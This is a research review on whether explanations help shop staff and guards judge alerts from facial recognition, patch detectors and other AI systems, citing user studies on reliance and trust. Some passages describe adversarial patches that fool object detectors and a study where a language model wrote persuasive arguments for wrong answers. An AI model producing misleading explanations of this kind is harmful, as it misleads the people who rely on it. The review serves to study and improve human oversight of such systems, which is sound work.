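Nobody seems to have published a case of a false patch alert in a shop, but other camera systems have led to false accusations. On 6 August 2026, two managers at a Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, London, refused to serve the comedy promoter Matt Arnold because of an incident earlier that week. He was innocent. The chain apologised and suspended facial recognition at the branch, according to LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*. Facewatch's system compares customers' faces with a watchlist of people linked to reported thefts or aggression and alerts staff.

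Both companies blame human error. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*, they say the software correctly recognised someone else and the managers then approached the wrong man. Arnold says he saw his own face circled in red on a monitor on his way out, which is hard to reconcile with that account. In January, staff at another London branch ordered out Warren Rajah, who had never been on the watchlist. There too, someone else in the shop had triggered the alert.

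If the companies are right, a better explanation of the match would not have helped either man. The managers needed to know whom the alert was about, and alerts can stay on their devices for up to an hour. An alert about a shopping cart is less likely to be linked to the wrong person because it belongs to one cart. But a patch alert concerns a sticker on a bottle, not the person who put it there. A thief could put a patch on a bottle and leave it on the shelf, where an honest customer could pick it up.

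Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98% accurate. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* reports that this figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but not what a shop worker does after an alert. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers between January and June. If 0.02% of them were wrong, that would be about 60 people in half a year, not including Arnold or Rajah.

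Some French supermarkets use software from the start-up Veesion that looks for suspicious gestures, such as putting an item into a bag, and sends staff a short video clip. The clip is a simple explanation because it shows what set off the alert. But Nelson Lopes, who manages a supermarket near Paris, says in The News International's *French supermarkets deploy AI to catch shoplifters as privacy debate looms* that the gesture may be ambiguous. A sticker on a bottle can also be ambiguous, because it might be a discount label or a child's decoration.

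### Trust, reliability and reliance

A patch detector is reliable if its alerts are usually right. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the detector, which may be higher or lower than its reliability warrants. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct alerts and rejecting false ones, so it can be judged only from a person's decisions on individual alerts.

The shop in the first section had nine correct alerts and about 300 false ones. A guard who trusts every alert catches nine thieves and accuses about 300 honest customers. A guard who ignores every alert judges 97% of them correctly but catches nobody. Explanations help if they lead the guard to accept more of the correct alerts or fewer of the false ones, without doing worse on the other kind.

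Many studies of explanations measure trust instead. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Among those that compared explanations with no explanations or with random ones, about half found that explanations raised trust and the other half could not confirm it. Colley and colleagues, for instance, found that explanations raised trust in a simulated self-driving car but not with real footage. Rong and colleagues also warn that what people say is often only weakly related to what they do. Some participants say they trust a model but don't follow its advice.

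### Choosing the better of two maps

Two user studies of saliency maps for object detectors also measured trust, and both had favourable results. Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE maps for YOLOv3 with maps for YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller and less accurate version. They used 242 objects that both models had detected correctly, so participants could not tell the models apart by their mistakes. For each object, five of 32 online workers compared the two maps. They preferred YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of the answers and YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%, and had no preference in the rest.

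A similar test of ODAM, which makes a separate map for each box, used 120 objects and two versions of another object detector. People favored the better version's maps in 38.2% of answers and the worse version's in 28.6%. Leaving out answers without a preference, people chose the better model 65% of the time in the first study and 57% in the second, where chance would give 50%. The gap in mAP between the models was also smaller in the second study, at about 6 points instead of 22.

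These results suggest that a buyer comparing two object detectors could learn a little from their maps. They don't show that a guard could use a single map to judge whether an alert is right, because participants in both studies saw only correct detections.

The ODAM paper also reports a test with right and wrong answers, in which people said which object in a crowded picture a map belonged to. They were right 94% of the time with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM. ODAM's higher accuracy is a practical advantage when a shopping cart is full, because the assistant has to know which item to take out. The assistant still has to judge for themselves whether anything is wrong with that item.

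### Noticing that a model is wrong

In the earliest of the studies on model errors, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) made faint changes to photographs that caused a classifier to mislabel them. They then asked online workers whether the classifier's label was relevant to the picture. In one round, the workers saw the whole altered photograph. In the other, they saw only the eight segments that LIME, an explanation method, rated as most important for the label. Five people judged each picture, and Stock and Cisse counted a label as acceptable if at least four agreed with it.

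People judged 22% of the labels produced by the attack acceptable when they saw whole pictures, and 31% when they saw explanations. Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the impact of adversarial errors on the user, but the increase means that more people accepted the attack's label. Sometimes the label was reasonable. In a photograph of a jeep that the classifier labelled "ambulance", the explanation highlighted a red cross on the vehicle. In other pictures, the explanation removed the surroundings and made a wrong label such as "torch" or "honeycomb" look plausible.

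At a checkout, the second effect would help the thief, because an assistant who sees only the printed square and not the rest of the bottle has less reason to object to the label "milk". A display for staff should therefore always show the whole item, as X-Detect's altered copies of the scene do.

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether people can anticipate a model's errors. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that a model confidently mislabels although people find them easy to label. The researchers divided 160 participants into four equal groups, which received saliency maps, example pictures, both or neither. For each of 89 images, participants chose which of two labels they thought the model had given. The other option was the true label if the model was wrong, or a label that the model often confused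 with the true one if it was right.

The table converts the coefficients of their statistical model into percentages for a typical participant and a typical kind of object:

| Participants who correctly predicted the model's label | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, natural adversarial image | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Model wrong, ordinary image | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
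| Model right, ordinary image | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the model would label an image as they did. With saliency maps, they expected about half of the adversarial errors instead of a quarter, and wrongly expected an error on only slightly more of the correctly labelled images (5% instead of 3%). Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps helped by showing that the model was relying on strange features. A printed square on a wine label is also a strange feature, so this result is the best reason to think that a saliency map could help with a patch, unless the attacker has kept the patch from showing up on the map.

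The examples helped about half as much as the maps with the adversarial errors, and people who saw the examples expected an error on 12% of the correctly labelled images. X-Detect explains its alerts with example pictures. Its examples may work better because it draws lines between matching points, whereas the participants in this study had to find the resemblance themselves. Still, the study gives no reason to prefer examples to maps.

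Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found the opposite with saliency maps. They told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a picture and asked them which of five labels it had given. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, made with three methods including Grad-CAM. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without the maps and 73% with them. Most workers took part in both conditions, so the researchers ran a second experiment with separate groups and the same 200 pictures for both. Accuracy was again lower with the maps, at 63% compared with 73% without them. In all, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers.

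The maps lowered people's accuracy most when the model had confused two things that look alike or had relied on the background, for example by predicting a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% on the look-alikes and from 59% to 41% on the background errors. People can often guess a look-alike mistake by looking for the most similar option, and the maps may have distracted them from doing so. Accuracy rose slightly when the model had relied on only part of an object or on another object in the picture, but these gains could have been due to chance. Shen and Huang showed all five maps at once, so one good map alone might have worked better.

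The two studies are easier to reconcile if noticing an error and working out its cause are different skills. Folke and colleagues' participants didn't know whether the model was wrong, and the maps made them more suspicious when it was. Shen and Huang's participants knew the model was wrong and had to work out what it had predicted. An assistant with a patch alert is closer to the position of Folke's participants, because the bill already shows what the object detector reported.

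Other studies of error detection have equally mixed results. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, people with explanations caught most of a model's wrong decisions in one study and about half in another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people with explanations were less able to spot wrong predictions. The effect of explanations also seems to depend on experience. Paleja and colleagues found that explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts', so a result from online workers may not hold for an experienced guard.

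### Convincing reasons for a wrong answer

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written to mislead. They gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short written explanation. The answer was right for ten questions and wrong for the other 30, for which a language model had written persuasive arguments supporting the wrong answer. The participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

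Participants relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of the ratings. In these cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. The misleading explanations thus worked on people who had no other basis for judging the answers. Trust in wrong answers was also about one point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

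Most shop assistants can tell wine from milk from their own knowledge, so a persuasive display should sway them less than someone guessing at a medical question. The danger is greater when they must tell apart two vintages of the same wine, or when they can't check a claim, such as that a pattern on a shirt would fool a camera. The study also measured stated trust rather than decisions, and its explanations were written arguments. A heat map that an attacker has moved away from the patch is misleading in a similar way, but nobody has measured how much people trust such heat maps.

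Participants' trust also fell gradually when they repeatedly noticed wrong answers, and recovered after a run of right ones. A guard who sees 300 false alerts for every nine correct ones would probably lose trust quickly, and might then dismiss the correct alerts too.

### Alerts at a security desk

The study closest to a guard's work comes from computer security. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked people to judge alerts from a system that looks for attacks on drone networks. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not working operators. Each judged the same 20 alerts, of which 14 were right and six wrong. One third saw only the system's verdict. Another third could also use a dashboard with charts, such as one showing which measurements had influenced the verdict most.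 The last third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

The participants decided once before using their interface and once afterwards, so the researchers could measure reliance in two ways. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the system was wrong. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high.

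| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in the dashboard group and 9 in the chatbot group. But accepting every alert would have scored 70%, four points below the dashboard group and one below the chatbot group. People with explanations were also much more likely to give up a correct judgement when the system was wrong. The chatbot group rated their explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard group did, but made slightly worse decisions.

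These figures also allow an estimate of how many right and wrong alerts each group accepted, if each decision was a simple yes or no. Let a be the share of right alerts that people accepted and w the share of wrong ones. Since 70% of the alerts were right:

agreement = 0.7a + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

For the dashboard group, agreement of 0.86 and accuracy of 0.74 give a = 0.93 for right alerts accepted and w = 0.70 for wrong alerts accepted. The same calculation gives a = 0.76 and w = 0.70 for the group that saw only the verdict, and a = 0.93 and w = 0.80 for the chatbot group. On this estimate, the dashboard was an improvement because it made people accept more right alerts without changing how many wrong ones they accepted, while the chatbot made people accept more of both. The dashboard group's low RSR then means either that other participants switched to rejecting a wrong alert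 after seeing the evidence, or that the groups differed from the start.

All three groups accepted most of the wrong alerts. If a guard did the same in the shop with nine correct and 300 false alerts, the results would be:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves the guard stops (of 9) | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Honest customers the guard accuses (of 300) | 210 | 210 | 240 |

A guard would soon learn that most alerts are false and become more sceptical than the participants, who saw mostly correct ones, so the real numbers of accusations would be lower. But the table shows why better accuracy in a study with mostly correct alerts can help a shop very little. Nearly all of the harm in a shop comes from false alerts, and explanations did not make people reject more of those.

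The results for reliance are also less certain than they appear. Nguyen and colleagues report significant differences on every measure, but their test statistics for reliance look too large for 57 people with these averages and spreads, perhaps because they counted several observations per person. A rough calculation gives about 10 for RSR, where they report 38, and about 1 for RAIR, where they report 11. Significance at the 5% level requires a value of about 6. With the recalculated values, the loss of self-reliance would still be significant, but the gain in RAIR would not.

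Nguyen and colleagues recommend interfaces that make the operator check the evidence before accepting an alert. In a shop, for example, the screen could ask the assistant to enter which product they are holding before it shows X-Detect's answer.

### Judging a patch alert

None of these studies gave patch alerts to shop assistants or guards. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that comes close. Users sort cards with pictures and Grad-CAM maps into "poisoned" and "benign", and a detection model learns from their choices. The researchers wanted to learn which explanations convince people and whether more robust explanations improve people's performance, but report no results.

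Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, a checkout assistant has the item in front of them, so they can judge an alert without an explanation by comparing the item with the bill. For example, if the cart holds a bottle of wine, the bill is wrong if it lists milk, and the alert is false if the bill lists the right wine. For most products, a photograph of the item next to the name on the bill would be enough to correct the price.

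X-Detect's displays could help when two products look alike, such as two wines from the same maker. Lines between matching points could direct the assistant to the part of the label that differs. A gap in the lines over a printed square could also help the assistant tell a patch from an ordinary mistake by the object detector. No explanation of the model's output can show whether the customer knew about the square, so an assistant who treats a convincing display as proof of theft could accuse the wrong person even when the alert is correct.

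Guards watching surveillance cameras can see a person the object detector missed, but they can't tell by looking whether a bold shirt is an attack or a fashion choice. An explanation can help more here, but it is also harder for the guard to check.

Rong and colleagues recommend that every user study include a group without explanations. In a checkout study, that group should still see the item and the bill, because assistants might do as well with only those as with X-Detect's matched pictures. Most alerts in the study should be false, as they would be in a shop.
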